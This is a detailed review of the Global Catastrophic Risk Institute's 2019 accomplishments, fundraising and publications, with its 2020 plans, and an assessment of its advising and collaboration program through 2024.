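# The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's review of its 2019 work and 2020 plans

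## GCRI and the goals it set at the end of 2018

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is a small nonprofit think tank in the United States. It works on global catastrophic risk, the risk of events that would severely harm human civilization worldwide, such as a nuclear war or a disaster involving advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In November 2019 its executive director, Seth Baum, published a review of the institute's year, with plans for 2020 and an appeal for donations. The review first appeared as a blog post titled "Summary of 2019-2020 GCRI Accomplishments, Plans, and Fundraising", and its present title comes from GCRI's *2019 Annual Report* (2019).

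Some readers will have found the review through the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. *EA Organization Updates* (Gertler, 2019) linked to it in a round-up of November 2019 news from 15 organizations.

Baum presented the review as an update on plans he had published a year earlier in GCRI's *2018 Annual Report* (2018) and four companion posts on accomplishments, research topics, organization and finances. Those plans are the standard for judging GCRI's 2019 work.

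### The institute and its method

Baum and Tony Barrett founded GCRI in 2011, late in the year, according to Futurism's *These Researchers Want to Prepare Us for the Post-Apocalypse*. According to GCRI, they had met at a conference of the Society for Risk Analysis, an academic and professional body for people who study all kinds of risk.

GCRI has no central office. That keeps costs down, and Baum argued in 2018 that it also helps with recruitment, since senior experts are often unwilling to relocate. When Baum (2015) answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, he was the only full-time employee. Others worked part-time for pay or volunteered, and some were academics whose day jobs overlapped with GCRI's research. The staffing had changed little by late 2018. Baum worked full-time, while Barrett, the director of research, and Robert de Neufville, the director of communications, spent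 most of their working hours in other jobs to earn enough income.

GCRI is legally a project of Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs (SEE), a public charity that acts as its fiscal sponsor. This arrangement makes donations to GCRI tax-deductible, and SEE handles the administration for a 6.5% overhead charge. In November 2018, GCRI replaced its outside associates with a council of senior advisors. It announced the change in its newsletter, along with new web pages for the seven topics it works on. Baum was still executive director in July 2026 (Baum, 2026). Barrett became a senior advisor after taking a post in the US government, and GCRI ended 2024 with its smallest team ever.

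Risk analysis, the founders' discipline, is the study of how likely a danger is and how much harm it would do. Baum explained in Gizmodo that GCRI assesses different disaster scenarios this way, then uses the results to find the best opportunities for reducing the risk. The second step, comparing possible actions, is called decision analysis.

Decision analysis is most useful when an action lowers one risk and raises another. GCRI's example is nuclear power, which could reduce the risk from climate change but increase the risk of nuclear war. Suppose a programme to build nuclear plants cuts the probability of a climate catastrophe by *a* and raises the probability of a nuclear war by *b*, and the two events would cause harm *C* and *N* respectively. The programme then lowers the total risk only if *a* × *C* is greater than *b* × *N*. All four numbers are hard to estimate. Baum acknowledged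 this and thought it often better to concentrate on simpler decisions that can be made without them.

The harm from a catastrophe depends heavily on what happens to the survivors. In 2015 Baum explained that GCRI used "global catastrophic risk" for catastrophes that could cause major *permanent* harm. That is close to the meaning of "existential risk", which covers threats of human extinction or lasting ruin. Under GCRI's definition, a disaster that civilization recovers from may matter far less than one of similar size that it doesn't recover from. Hardly anyone had studied which disasters civilization would recover from.

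### What GCRI planned for 2019

GCRI counted six research papers for 2018. Two modelled nuclear war, one its probability and the other its impacts. Two dealt with skepticism and misinformation about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. A paper on asteroids made a wider point about uncertainty in catastrophic risk, and *Long-term trajectories of human civilization* examined whether extinction deserves priority over catastrophes that some people survive.

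Besides writing papers, GCRI did "outreach", its word for talking directly to governments, companies and other decision-makers. Its staff discussed AI and national security with senior congressional staff. Baum wrote that this had a tangible effect on the policy conversation, chiefly by raising concern about unintended harm from AI. In the 2018 report he named no congressional office, bill or document that changed as a result, so an outsider has little to check. GCRI produced the year's papers and outreach with about 1.5 full-time workers and about $140,000.

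Baum came to think in 2018 that GCRI's effect on the risks depended less on understanding them better than on turning existing understanding into action, and this view shaped the new goals. He also thought GCRI was too small to do much of either, so he proposed "scaling up" by raising more money and employing more people. The goals for 2019 were as follows.

1. Raise $1.5 million or more.
2. Employ Barrett and de Neufville full-time alongside Baum, with three years' funding for all three, and then look for further collaborators.
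3. Make outreach a larger share of the work, and align research more closely with it.
4. Mentor people who want to work on global catastrophic risk, and help other organizations find staff among them.
5. Help funders assess other groups' projects.
6. Pursue a plan on each of GCRI's seven topics.

Only the first two goals included numbers; Baum set no target for papers, meetings or people mentored. Several of the later goals depended on the first. For example, funders sometimes asked GCRI for advice on where to give, but Baum saw a conflict of interest in advising them while GCRI was itself short of money.

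The plans for the seven topics were these:

| Topic | Plan for 2019 |
|---|---|
| Aftermath of global catastrophe | Study how well survivors would fare, so as to compare risks and find ways to aid survivors |
| Artificial intelligence | Develop practical ways to reduce the risk, using social science and outreach; complete a round of expert interviews on the risk; finish some studies of AI ethics |
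| Cross-risk evaluation and prioritization | Work out how to divide money and attention among risks, and how to handle technologies that lower some risks and raise others |
| Nanotechnology | Assess whether long-term nanotechnology deserves more attention |
| Nuclear war | Take GCRI's existing risk analysis to policymakers and philanthropists |
| Risk and decision analysis | Continue analyses of specific risks, and develop guidelines for using such analysis |
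| Solutions and strategy | Develop ways to reduce specific risks, and promote practical approaches among others in the field |

Baum said cross-risk evaluation was conceptually central to GCRI. He argued that without it, people may put resources in the wrong place or even increase the total risk by accident. No funder had given this work significant money. If that continued, GCRI would "chip away" at it with whatever time it could spare.

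In his nuclear plan, Baum hoped to use analysis to influence the international debate over disarmament. He observed that one side argues for fewer nuclear weapons because such weapons make war more destructive, while the other wants to keep them because deterrence makes war less likely. The first argument concerns severity and the second probability, so both could be correct. Baum proposed to point this out to each side and suggest that they look for the policy with the lowest overall risk. He admitted that the project was ambitious, given how entrenched the two camps were. Even if they agreed on this method, they would still have to agree on how much deterrence lowers the probability of war, which is a large part of their disagreement.

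Baum observed that long-term nanotechnology, also known as atomically precise manufacturing, had been actively debated 10 to 20 years earlier but had since almost vanished from discussion. So few people still worked on it that a journal published a paper by Baum and Steven Umbrello, a former junior associate of GCRI, after one peer review instead of the usual two or three. Journals even asked Baum to review Umbrello's other papers. But Baum was unsure how much attention the subject should get. The technology might reduce the risk from climate change while increasing the risk from AI, in which case obscurity could be a good thing. He recommended a small initial investment, preferably in researchers whose work would not attract much notice.

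He also had doubts about risk analysis, GCRI's main tool. The expert interviews on AI risk had taken so much time that he wondered whether they were worth it. More generally, he wrote, risk analysis can be expensive and inconclusive, and decision-makers may ignore the results. The planned guidelines were meant to establish when it is worth doing.

Baum warned readers of the 2018 report that the plans covered more work than GCRI could probably do in 2019. Much of it could run into later years, and the choice of topics would depend largely on what funders would pay for. Because the topic plans were closer to a list of options for donors than a schedule, GCRI could leave a topic untouched in 2019 without necessarily falling short. Its fundraising and hiring goals are a stricter test of how it did that year.

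### The $1.5 million target

GCRI's $1.5 million target, spread over three years, comes to $500,000 a year. GCRI reported that it had operated on $100,000 to $150,000 a year for several years, so the target meant a budget three to five times as large. It had never raised more than about $200,000 in a year.

The staff would grow more slowly than the budget. It would double, from about 1.5 full-time workers to three, while spending would increase by a factor of about 3.6, from $140,000 to $500,000. Spending per worker would rise from roughly $93,000 to $167,000. Part of the difference is a modest reserve for extra hires, contract work and other expenses. Another part is probably higher pay, since Baum had frequently worked for well below the market rate to keep GCRI going. The 2018 papers cost little partly because he accepted low pay, and a larger GCRI could not count on every new employee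 to do the same.

Why had GCRI raised so little before? Baum gave four reasons in the companion post on finances:

- Organizations often need to be large to attract the kind of money that would make them large. He called this a chicken-and-egg problem and thought it biased funders against small groups.
- Few funders supported work on global catastrophic risk at all. The National Science Foundation and other US government programs generally preferred risks that they considered more probable and less speculative. GCRI had received some money from the Department of Homeland Security, but that grant program was no longer active.
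- Funders who did care about catastrophic risk almost always gave for one specific risk, whereas GCRI specialized in working across several.
- Baum himself had "not always been the most capable fundraiser", and was working to improve with help from advisors and colleagues.

The 2018 report, which summarized the companion posts for a wider audience, includes the first three reasons but omits the fourth. The omission matters to a prospective donor because the fourth is the only reason that places the difficulty with the person asking for the money rather than with funders. Baum's account doesn't show how much each reason contributed. He thought the outlook was improving because funding for the field had recently grown.

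To support the case for a larger budget, Baum quoted an outside reviewer, writing under a pseudonym, who had found GCRI's spending "shockingly low considering their productivity". The reviewer had surveyed the AI safety research of 2017 to help donors decide where to give, and put GCRI's spending that year at about $117,000. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that works on the mathematics of safe AI, had spent roughly $1.9 million.

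This praise came from someone outside GCRI, but it covered only part of GCRI's work. The reviewer judged organizations almost entirely by their papers on AI and set outreach aside, partly because it is hard to measure. The reviewer also suspected that pushing governments to regulate AI research could backfire by turning AI researchers against safety work. Baum was therefore using praise for GCRI's papers to raise money for a plan that gave more weight to outreach, which the reviewer did not credit.

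In December 2018, Gordon Irlam made the first large contribution toward the target, giving $250,000. That was one sixth of the target and more than GCRI had ever raised in a year. Irlam restricted the gift to research and outreach on AI, and GCRI planned to use it mainly to pay Baum and de Neufville during 2019. Irlam said he hoped it would help GCRI grow, so that society and companies would respond well to artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-like abilities).

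The money covered six projects:

- improving how companies handle AI risks, beginning with outreach to people at AI companies;
- research and outreach on AI in national security and the military;
- a study of how far AI ethics favors humans over other beings;
- ways for AI groups to cooperate and avoid races in which they cut corners on safety;
- lessons from the governance of other risks, with an emphasis on AI;
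- finding, training and mentoring people who want to work on AI and global catastrophic risk.

The last of these gave GCRI a way to pursue its mentoring goal, and the gift made de Neufville's full-time post feasible. Barrett's post still lacked funding, and Baum called it the next fundraising priority, possibly along with another senior hire whom he would discuss only in private. None of the six projects was devoted to nuclear war, nanotechnology or the aftermath of a catastrophe, so work on those topics would need other funding.

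## Research and outreach in 2019

GCRI reported in its review of 2019 that its choice of topics that year depended largely on funding. Most of the money was for AI, so AI became the main focus. GCRI also did some work on cross-risk evaluation, risk and decision analysis, nuclear war, and solutions and strategy. It did none on nanotechnology or the aftermath of global catastrophe, though it still considered both important.

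GCRI listed five publications for 2019: two research papers, a book review, a short article for professionals and an essay for the general public. Only one of the five is mainly about AI, but GCRI said that many of the papers it had worked on that year were still in peer review. A year earlier, Baum had planned to complete a round of expert interviews on AI risk, but he didn't mention them in the 2019 review.

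### Nuclear explosives against asteroids

A nuclear explosion might push an asteroid off a collision course with Earth. But the explosives are physically the same as nuclear weapons, so a program that keeps them ready could also affect the risk of war. In *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection*, Baum (2019) tried to work out whether such a program would raise or lower total risk. The paper appeared in *Risk Analysis*, the main journal of the Society for Risk Analysis.

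Baum had to estimate how much a nuclear program would reduce the risk from asteroids. The reduction is smaller than the whole risk because there are other, less controversial ways to deflect an asteroid. If space agencies use those methods wherever they can, they may need nuclear explosives only for the largest and most imminent collisions, which are very rare and very destructive. The benefit of the program is, in effect, the probability of such a collision, multiplied by the harm it would do and by the chance that a nuclear explosive would prevent it when nothing else could.

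The effect on war is harder to estimate. Baum considered how a deflection program might affect nuclear disarmament and the use of nuclear weapons in conflict. A country that needs nuclear explosives to deflect asteroids has a reason to keep some that it might otherwise dismantle. Whether that is dangerous depends on how well nuclear deterrence works, which has long been disputed.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that without the program countries would disarm and there would then be a 2% chance of a major war doing 100 units of harm, for an expected harm of 2 units. Suppose that with the program they would keep their weapons, and a war would do 400 units of harm. The program would then reduce the expected harm from war only if deterrence cut the chance of war to less than 0.5%. If the chance were higher than that, the program would increase the risk from war, and would be worth having only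 if it reduced the risk from asteroids by more.

Baum could not determine whether nuclear deflection of asteroids would raise or lower the total risk. In GCRI's summary of the paper, he judged, with low confidence, that it would tend to increase the risk. In the 2019 review, he wrote that asteroid risk may be much smaller than the risk of nuclear war, but that nuclear deflection "may still bring a net decrease in risk". The paper's inconclusive result allows for that possibility, but donors reading the review would not have learned that Baum leaned the other way.

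Baum thought the paper was valuable mainly for its framework and for a better understanding of the decision, and less for any specific numbers. That seems fair, since the analysis narrows the case for nuclear deflection to a small class of collisions even without giving a final answer. It also supports the doubt he had expressed in 2018, that risk analysis can take a lot of work and still be inconclusive. The same framework applies to other actions that trade one catastrophic risk for another. One of GCRI's examples is a world government, which could improve international cooperation but could also become a repressive dictatorship.

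Baum soon returned to the subject in a follow-up paper, which GCRI introduces in *Accounting for Violent Conflict Risk in Planetary Defense Decisions*. The follow-up adds another danger: even if nobody uses nuclear explosives in space, an asteroid that hits the Earth or explodes in the atmosphere could look like an attack.

### Lessons for AI

The other research paper was a chapter written for an edited book. Baum, de Neufville and colleagues (2022), in *Lessons for artificial intelligence from other global risks*, looked at four risks that people had studied for longer than AI. De Neufville set out what they took from each in GCRI's summary of the chapter:

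- **Biotechnology.** Like AI, it is risky but has many beneficial uses. The 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists discussed the safety of combining DNA from different organisms, shows how a controversy over such a technology can play out. So does the continuing dispute over gain-of-function research, which gives viruses and other organisms new abilities, sometimes dangerous ones.
- **Nuclear weapons.** Major military powers may see AI as vital to their strategy, as they did nuclear weapons. The race to build the first atomic bombs therefore suggests what a race to build advanced AI could be like.
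- **Global warming.** Powerful companies contribute to both risks in pursuit of profit. Fossil fuel companies played down the dangers of global warming, and AI companies could do the same with theirs.
- **Asteroids.** The idea of a catastrophic asteroid impact once struck many people as funny. Policymakers came to take it seriously anyway, so a risk that sounds like science fiction can still get a proper response.

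The chapter also has more general lessons. People may not act on a risk even when it is extremely severe. Their incentives and their cultural and intellectual leanings affect how they see a risk, perhaps most strongly when its size is uncertain. Whether an effort to reduce a risk succeeds often depends on the support of those who stand to lose from it. Broad social and political conditions heavily influence both the risks and the attempts to deal with them.

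The four histories offer differing guidance to people working on AI. At Asilomar, scientists met to consider limits on their own research, whereas the builders of the atomic bomb were racing an enemy in wartime. Readers still have to decide which situation AI resembles more, and the answer could change as governments and companies change their minds about AI. The lesson about people who stand to lose is probably the most practical. It implies that AI safety measures need support from AI developers, and that GCRI should therefore be talking to them.

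GCRI counted the chapter among its 2019 publications, and Baum wrote in the review that it had "already been published". GCRI had posted the text on its own website by late November 2019, but the book, *The Global Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, came out on 24 April 2022. By the usual standard of publication, the asteroid paper was the only research paper on the 2019 list that had come out.

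### The shorter pieces

In September 2019, *Science* published Baum's review of *End Times*, an introduction to global catastrophic risk by the journalist Bryan Walsh. In the conclusion of its review of 2019, GCRI told potential donors that it had published work in "top journals such as Science and Risk Analysis". This is true, but the work in *Science* was a one-page book review, not research, and the book describes GCRI's own work. An essay for the website BBC Future summarized *Long-term trajectories of human civilization*, a paper GCRI had already counted for 2018. The essay brought the question of what happens after a catastrophe to a wider audience in a year when GCRI did no new research on it.

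The more substantial article, *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum 2019), explained to professional decision analysts why their methods are hard to apply to this subject. Baum tended to define a global catastrophe as the collapse of modern global civilization, which has never happened, so there is no record from which to calculate its frequency. There is also an "observation selection effect", meaning that if such a catastrophe had happened, we might not be here to notice. Our survival so far is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

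Baum's answer was to use indirect evidence, including expert opinion, the physics of asteroid impacts and events that came close to disaster. GCRI had compiled a list of 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war, some of which came much closer than others. In 2018 Hawaii's emergency agency sent out a false warning of an incoming missile and took 38 minutes to correct it. This could have led to nuclear war only if someone with the authority to launch had received the warning and acted on it in that time, and Baum knew of no sign that this nearly happened. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was far more dangerous. But historians disagree about how close many of the incidents came to war, so the list doesn't give a clear probability.

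The article also discusses how to get people to use the results. A government that commissions a risk analysis at least has a reason to read it, but analysts of global catastrophic risk mostly do the work because they care about it, and nobody is waiting for their findings. Baum described two approaches that he and his colleagues had developed. One is to explain why they think reducing these risks is so important. The other is to look for measures that decision-makers would want for other reasons and that also reduce a catastrophic risk. This second approach requires understanding the decision-makers and their institutions, which was part of the argument for doing more outreach.

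### Outreach

GCRI spoke at eight events in 2019. Four were conferences or workshops on asteroids, nuclear weapons, artificial general intelligence and effective altruism. The other four were hosted by university groups and a local effective altruism group. GCRI was also due to host a session at the annual meeting of the Society for Risk Analysis.

GCRI talked with governments about the design of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which France and Canada had proposed and which was later renamed the Global Partnership on AI. It thought it could contribute because it knew both AI and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a similar body that assesses climate research for governments. GCRI also discussed the implications of AI for policy on nuclear weapons and the environment, and of nuclear weapons for policy on asteroids and comets. For this work, its staff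 went to a United Nations conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and to the Swedish government's residence in New York.

GCRI talked with people in the private sector about how to encourage companies to develop AI safely when their financial interests may conflict with the public good. The review does not name any companies.

Outsiders can check the public talks, since they were at named events and GCRI keeps a list of its speaking engagements. Baum acknowledged that he could not report the private conversations in full. GCRI said it had made "valuable contributions" to the discussions about the international panel, but it didn't say what it had proposed or whether anyone adopted it. The review therefore supports the claim that GCRI took part in the discussions, but not that it changed how the Global Partnership turned out.

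The 2019 review does not mention work with the US Congress, which was the main item of outreach in the 2018 report. Baum described no follow-up to the discussions there about AI and national security, although Irlam's gift covered outreach on this subject. The work may have gone on in private, but a donor impressed by it in 2018 could not tell from the review whether it had continued, succeeded or stopped. A year later, GCRI (2020) did report some related outreach to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US government advisory body.

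One of GCRI's goals for 2019 was to make outreach a larger share of its work. Neither annual report gives the amount of time staff spent on outreach, so it is unclear whether the share grew.

Some people doubted that more outreach to governments was a good idea. The pseudonymous reviewer whom Baum had quoted in 2018 warned again in a December 2019 survey that pushing for AI regulation could backfire. Baum, speaking for himself and not for GCRI, replied in a comment that a lot of AI policy doesn't restrict anything and deals with matters such as coordination and common standards. He also thought experts could have more influence on AI than on many issues, because voters were not yet paying attention to it. But he agreed that anyone working on policy should consider how AI researchers will react. GCRI's conversations about an international panel fit his description of policy that doesn't mainly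 restrict research.

### Why did output fall?

GCRI acknowledged in its 2019 review that it had published less than in earlier years. It attributed the drop partly to timing, since nearly all the papers it had worked on in 2018 came out that year, while many of those from 2019 were still in peer review. GCRI said it had also been writing more slowly "for the last couple of years" to keep its standards high, and now thought it might have been too cautious. It was also still learning how to run a larger organization, and de Neufville, in his first year as a full-time employee, needed time to get up to speed.

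The last two explanations are only partial. If GCRI had been writing slowly for a couple of years, it was already doing so in 2018, when it counted six research papers. A new full-time employee who is still learning the job may not add much at first, but that better explains why output didn't rise than why it fell. Training him would have taken some of Baum's time, though Baum didn't give this as a reason.

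The survey's conclusions were in rot13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, so that readers could make up their own minds first. The reviewer had been very impressed in the past by how much GCRI produced on a low budget, but also noticed the drop, writing that "output has actually decreased" in 2019, which was meant to be the year of scaling up. The reviewer still planned to donate, in case this was just bad timing, but wanted to see more the following year.

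This judgment covered only part of GCRI's work, because the survey was about AI safety research and included little about outreach. It discussed three of the five publications, but not the *Science* review or the BBC essay. Even so, GCRI's own records show a drop by any count. The table uses the research papers listed in GCRI's annual reports and the dates in *Publications*, a list on its website.

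| Year | Research papers in the annual report | Academic articles by date of issue | All publications by date of issue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2018 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| 2019 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 2020 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 2021 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The columns differ because journals often put a paper online long before assigning it to an issue, and because the annual reports leave out some items. The 2018 and 2021 figures include reports that GCRI issued itself. The 2019 figure from the annual report includes the book chapter that came out in 2022.

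Natural variation may partly explain GCRI's low output in 2019. Its list has only three academic articles for 2014 and three for 2016, so 2019 was not its first year with few publications. If peer review alone had delayed the 2019 papers, 2020 should have been unusually productive, with the delayed papers coming out on top of the new ones, but GCRI's seven publications that year were four research papers, a book review and two essays. GCRI counted six research papers across 2019 and 2020, compared with the 12 that two years at the 2018 rate would have produced.

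Some of the 2020 work cannot have been in peer review in November 2019, since both essays were about the COVID-19 pandemic. One of the research papers was probably not in review then either, because it replied to an article that GCRI described as recent. That paper discussed when quantifying a risk is worth the effort, which made some progress on a question Baum had hoped to answer with guidelines in 2019. Peer review could have delayed the other three papers. The pandemic may have slowed other work, though GCRI said that its effect on operations was relatively limited because the staff already worked remotely.

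GCRI had also expected de Neufville to publish several works in the year after the review. By the end of 2020, it had listed only one new item by him, an essay on the pandemic in *California Magazine*. His research paper with Baum on how groups can work together to improve the outcomes of AI came out in August 2021.

In the next survey, in December 2020, the reviewer summarized the year's four research papers but did not revisit whether output had recovered. The reviewer also quoted a citation count for 2016 to 2020 in which GCRI came second among organizations doing non-technical work on AI safety. This reflects well on the research as a whole, but a five-year total is little evidence about 2019.

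Output recovered in 2021. The nine publications in GCRI's *2021 Annual Report* (2021), all on AI, were five journal articles, a conference paper, a technical report, a short comment and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Several dealt with subjects that Irlam had funded in December 2018, including how companies govern AI, how to avoid dangerous races and whether AI ethics gives too much weight to humans. Some of the work begun in 2019 may therefore have taken two years or more to appear, much longer than GCRI had led donors to expect.

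Delays in peer review account for some of the drop in 2019, but additional authors probably did more than a backlog to return GCRI's output to its earlier level. Baum was the sole author of all four research papers in 2020, whereas every publication in the 2021 report had more than one author, and many of the authors came from outside GCRI. GCRI itself attributed the increase to a growing team and its network of collaborators.

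## The advising and collaboration program

GCRI found some of those collaborators through a program it started in May 2019. GCRI invited anyone interested in global catastrophic risk to ask for its advice or propose working together. The program was its main step toward the 2018 goal of mentoring newcomers. In the 2019 review, GCRI called the program "a great success" and concluded that many people wanted help with careers in the field and weren't getting it, and that GCRI could operate at a larger scale.

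### The open call

In *GCRI Call for Advisees and Collaborators*, de Neufville described the call as preliminary, informal, and open to people at any career stage, from students to established scholars and professionals. Some might contribute to GCRI's own work, especially on AI policy or on comparing risks, while others might mainly want advice. For example, a policy expert could ask how to apply their skills to catastrophic risk, and a student could ask what to study. Organizations looking for staff could also write in, and GCRI would see whether anyone in its network suited them.

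People applied by sending one email. De Neufville asked them to describe their background and interests, say what they hoped to get from GCRI and where they lived, and include a CV or a link to a professional website. When a reader asked what GCRI wanted from the call, he replied that the institute hoped to encourage talented people to make careers in the field and to get to know them.

GCRI had no money to pay collaborators, though it was trying to raise some. People with a salary or a scholarship can more easily work for free, so the lack of pay probably limited who could join a project. It would have mattered less to those who only wanted advice. GCRI particularly encouraged people from underrepresented groups to apply, some of whom may have been unable to afford to volunteer.

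De Neufville also stated some preference for people in the United States or elsewhere in the Americas, "for logistical reasons". He didn't specify them, but time zones would be an obvious one for a program run mostly by phone and video.

### The first round

GCRI's *Summary of 2019 Advising and Collaboration Program* (2019) describes the program as "a bit of an experiment" that funding from the year before made possible. GCRI had not known how many people would respond or whether the conversations would be useful to either side.

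By the time of the 2019 review, GCRI had interacted with more than 50 people, from undergraduates to senior scholars. It had held 40 one-to-one advising sessions, three group sessions, five themed group calls and one in-person meeting. It had made 27 private introductions, either between participants or to people GCRI knew. GCRI said the work cost very little and that its main expense was a $150 subscription to an internet phone service.

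The $150 phone bill excludes staff time, which was the main cost. If each of the 49 sessions, calls and meetings took three hours of staff time, including preparation and follow-up, the total would be 147 hours, or nearly four weeks of full-time work for one person. At GCRI's 2018 spending of roughly $93,000 per full-time worker, that time would cost about $7,000, more than 40 times the phone bill. The true figure could be higher, because GCRI also had to read applications and arrange introductions, and more than one employee may have joined some calls.

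Even $7,000 is not much for advising 50 people. If the estimate is roughly right, the program also explains little of the drop in GCRI's publications that year, since four weeks is a small part of two full-time employees' working year.

GCRI published an account by one participant, Jia Yuan Loke, a recent graduate who had moved home to Singapore in April 2019 to become a research associate at Singapore Management University's fairly new Centre for AI and Data Governance. GCRI had been in contact with Loke at university, and they reconnected through the program that summer. Loke's case shows that the preference for the Americas didn't exclude people elsewhere. But Loke already had a job in AI policy and already knew GCRI, so the program didn't bring Loke into the field.

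Dakota Norris, another participant from 2019, described the experience two years later in testimonials that GCRI collected from the 2021 round. Norris first approached GCRI with an interest in catastrophic risk from a business perspective. GCRI introduced Norris to several people in the field, who gave detailed comments on Norris's ideas. It also supplied long reading lists, invited Norris to discussions on special topics and asked for comments on an article it was about to submit. Norris volunteered a few hours to format another article.

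Norris then worked on Indigenous development and climate change, and came back to GCRI with a new interest in how Indigenous topics relate to catastrophic risk. By late 2021, Norris was a master's student at the University of Saskatchewan and was working with GCRI on "moral circle expansion", which means widening the range of beings whose interests people consider. Norris's case is better evidence of a lasting effect than Loke's, because the contact led to a joint project. It also shows why a review written six months after the open call could include little about results.

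### Later rounds and their numbers

The second round, in January 2020, was narrower. GCRI invited inquiries about nine AI projects that Irlam was funding, and asked people with other interests to wait for a broader call later in the year. GCRI seems never to have issued that call, since its website lists only one call for 2020 and its annual report for that year describes only one round.

GCRI now had a little money to pay participants who contributed substantially to the AI projects, though others still worked as volunteers. The most popular project was on how companies govern AI, which interested 19 of the 60 people who responded between January and July. GCRI acknowledged that advising newcomers might seem to take time from its own projects, but said that in its experience the two could help each other. That seems more likely when everyone is working on the same projects than under the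 2019 call, which covered any aspect of catastrophic risk.

The 2021 round was much larger. In its *Summary of the 2021 Advising and Collaboration Program* (2021), GCRI reported 96 inquiries between May and October and said it had spoken with 81 of the people who inquired. AI policy attracted the most interest, but people also asked about subjects such as nuclear war, biosecurity and theology. The table compares the first three rounds.

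| Round | People | One-to-one sessions or calls | Introductions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2019 | More than 50 | 40 | 27 |
| January to July 2020 | 45 | 41 | 13 |
| May to October 2021 | 81 | 99 | 44 |

GCRI's yearly counts of people are hard to compare. GCRI wrote that it had spoken with more than twice as many people in 2021 as in any previous year, but its 2021 figure of 81 is only 62% more than the 50 it gave for 2020. It had also reported interacting with more than 50 people in 2019.

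GCRI probably compared only the people who responded to its open call. The 45 people in the table for 2020 are 36 who responded to the call and nine whom GCRI spoke with as part of an online effective altruism conference. In October 2020, GCRI corrected its summary of the round to make clear that the 36 had responded to the call. All 81 people in 2021 had also responded to the open call, and 81 is more than twice 36.

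GCRI didn't explain how it made the comparison, but for 2019 it may have counted only the people it advised individually. If each of the 40 one-to-one sessions was with a different person, the claim is barely true, because twice 40 is 80. The total of more than 50 could then include people who only exchanged emails or joined a group call.

The one-to-one calls and introductions are more reliable measures, and both grew strongly from 2019 to 2021. GCRI said it made 60% more introductions in 2021 than in any previous year, which is consistent with the rise from 27 to 44.

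The growth had stopped by 2022, when GCRI said it had collaborated with fewer people (*Summary of the 2022 Advising and Collaboration Program*, 2022). GCRI ran a fifth round in 2023 and a sixth in 2024. It spoke with 23 people in the sixth round, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2024), less than half the 2019 figure. By the end of 2024, GCRI had its smallest team ever. That year's open call also went out in September, according to the *Summary of the 2024 Advising and Collaboration Program* (2024), which left less time for calls that year. The lower number may therefore reflect GCRI's limited capacity more than a lack of demand for advice.

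### Was there a large unmet demand?

GCRI concluded from the first round that there was a large unmet demand for support with careers in global catastrophic risk, especially in places where few people worked on it. The response certainly showed demand, since more than 50 people took up an offer that GCRI, a small organization, had mainly advertised through its own website, its newsletter and a forum post.

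Later figures suggest even more people applied. GCRI said its 96 inquiries in 2021 were 25% more than in any previous year, so the busiest earlier year must have had about 77. That was probably 2019, since GCRI had received 60 in the 2020 round by July. If so, GCRI received many more inquiries in 2019 than it had sessions to offer. It had warned in the call that it could not engage with everyone.

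The requests GCRI received don't show that the demand was unmet, because asking for free advice takes little effort and some of the people who asked were also getting help elsewhere. Uliana Certan, who joined in 2021, had already used the advice of 80,000 Hours, an organization that helps people find careers that do a lot of good. Certan then joined a mentoring program for women and non-binary people, which introduced Certan to GCRI. Allan Suresh, an undergraduate in India, had been looking for an internship and joined the advising program that same year after learning that GCRI wasn't offering any. Suresh did have an unmet need, but it was partly for something the program didn't provide.

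The claim about places without much of a community is harder to assess. Most respondents lived in North America or Europe in 2020, and in the United States or the United Kingdom in 2021, where much of the field already works. But GCRI's preference for the Americas, which it repeated in 2020, may have discouraged people elsewhere, and a call in English on websites that people in the field read will not reach everyone. Country is also a crude measure of isolation, since a student in Saskatchewan may be as isolated from the field as one in Singapore.

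GCRI could have tested the claim by asking applicants where else they had looked for help and whether they found it. It could then have compared the answers from people near other organizations in the field with those from people far away.

### Could GCRI operate at a larger scale?

The first round included 49 sessions, calls and meetings over about six months, or roughly two a week. Managing them took some organization, but to scale up to a staff of three or more, GCRI would also have to pay people, supervise their work and see that they finished it. Most conversations in the program carried no such obligations, and the participants who contributed to projects in 2019 were volunteers.

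Elsewhere in the review, GCRI claimed more modestly that the program had given it "some experience operating at a larger scale". The figures support this claim, but they don't show that GCRI could produce more research with more people. Its publications fell in the year it first ran the program.

The 2021 round is better evidence, because GCRI held more than twice as many individual calls that year as in 2019 and also published more. But it had a larger staff by then. GCRI said that McKenna Fitzgerald, who had joined as a project manager in 2020, played an essential part in running the round. GCRI's results in 2021 therefore depended partly on hiring it had not yet done when it wrote the 2019 review.

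### Collaborators, fellows and papers

The 2019 review includes hardly any results beyond counts of activity. GCRI said that some people it had met through the program could join its work if it had the money, but it didn't name them or list any project they had completed. It also didn't mention anyone whom another organization had hired through the program, although the open call had offered to help with that. GCRI did recruit some participants to its projects in 2020.

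In 2021, GCRI created a fellowship to recognize its best collaborators. It doesn't take applications, and chooses the fellows from people who worked with it that year. Eight of the first 12 fellows had taken part in the 2021 round of the advising and collaboration program, and two more in earlier rounds. The 12 came from seven countries, according to GCRI's announcement, *The Inaugural 2021 GCRI Fellowship Program*. GCRI named four fellows in 2022 and three in 2024, one of whom was working on developing the field in Africa.

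Four participants from the 2021 round were also due to present research with GCRI at that year's Society for Risk Analysis meeting, which none of them had attended before. One of them, Aaron Martin, a doctoral student in sociology at Rutgers University, was studying how much attention US policymakers had paid to asteroids and comets over three decades. GCRI had already worked out many of the study's main ideas, and Martin contributed a sociologist's perspective. Norris and another participant, Manon Gouiran, were preparing a paper on moral circle expansion.

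GCRI expected several joint papers from the 2021 round, but these were still in progress when it wrote that year's annual report. The program can account for only part of the recovery in publications that year. Andrea Owe, who worked on three of the nine publications, first came to GCRI as an intern in 2018, before the program existed. The Stockholm Resilience Centre, which led the work on another, had co-hosted an event in 2019 at which GCRI spoke.

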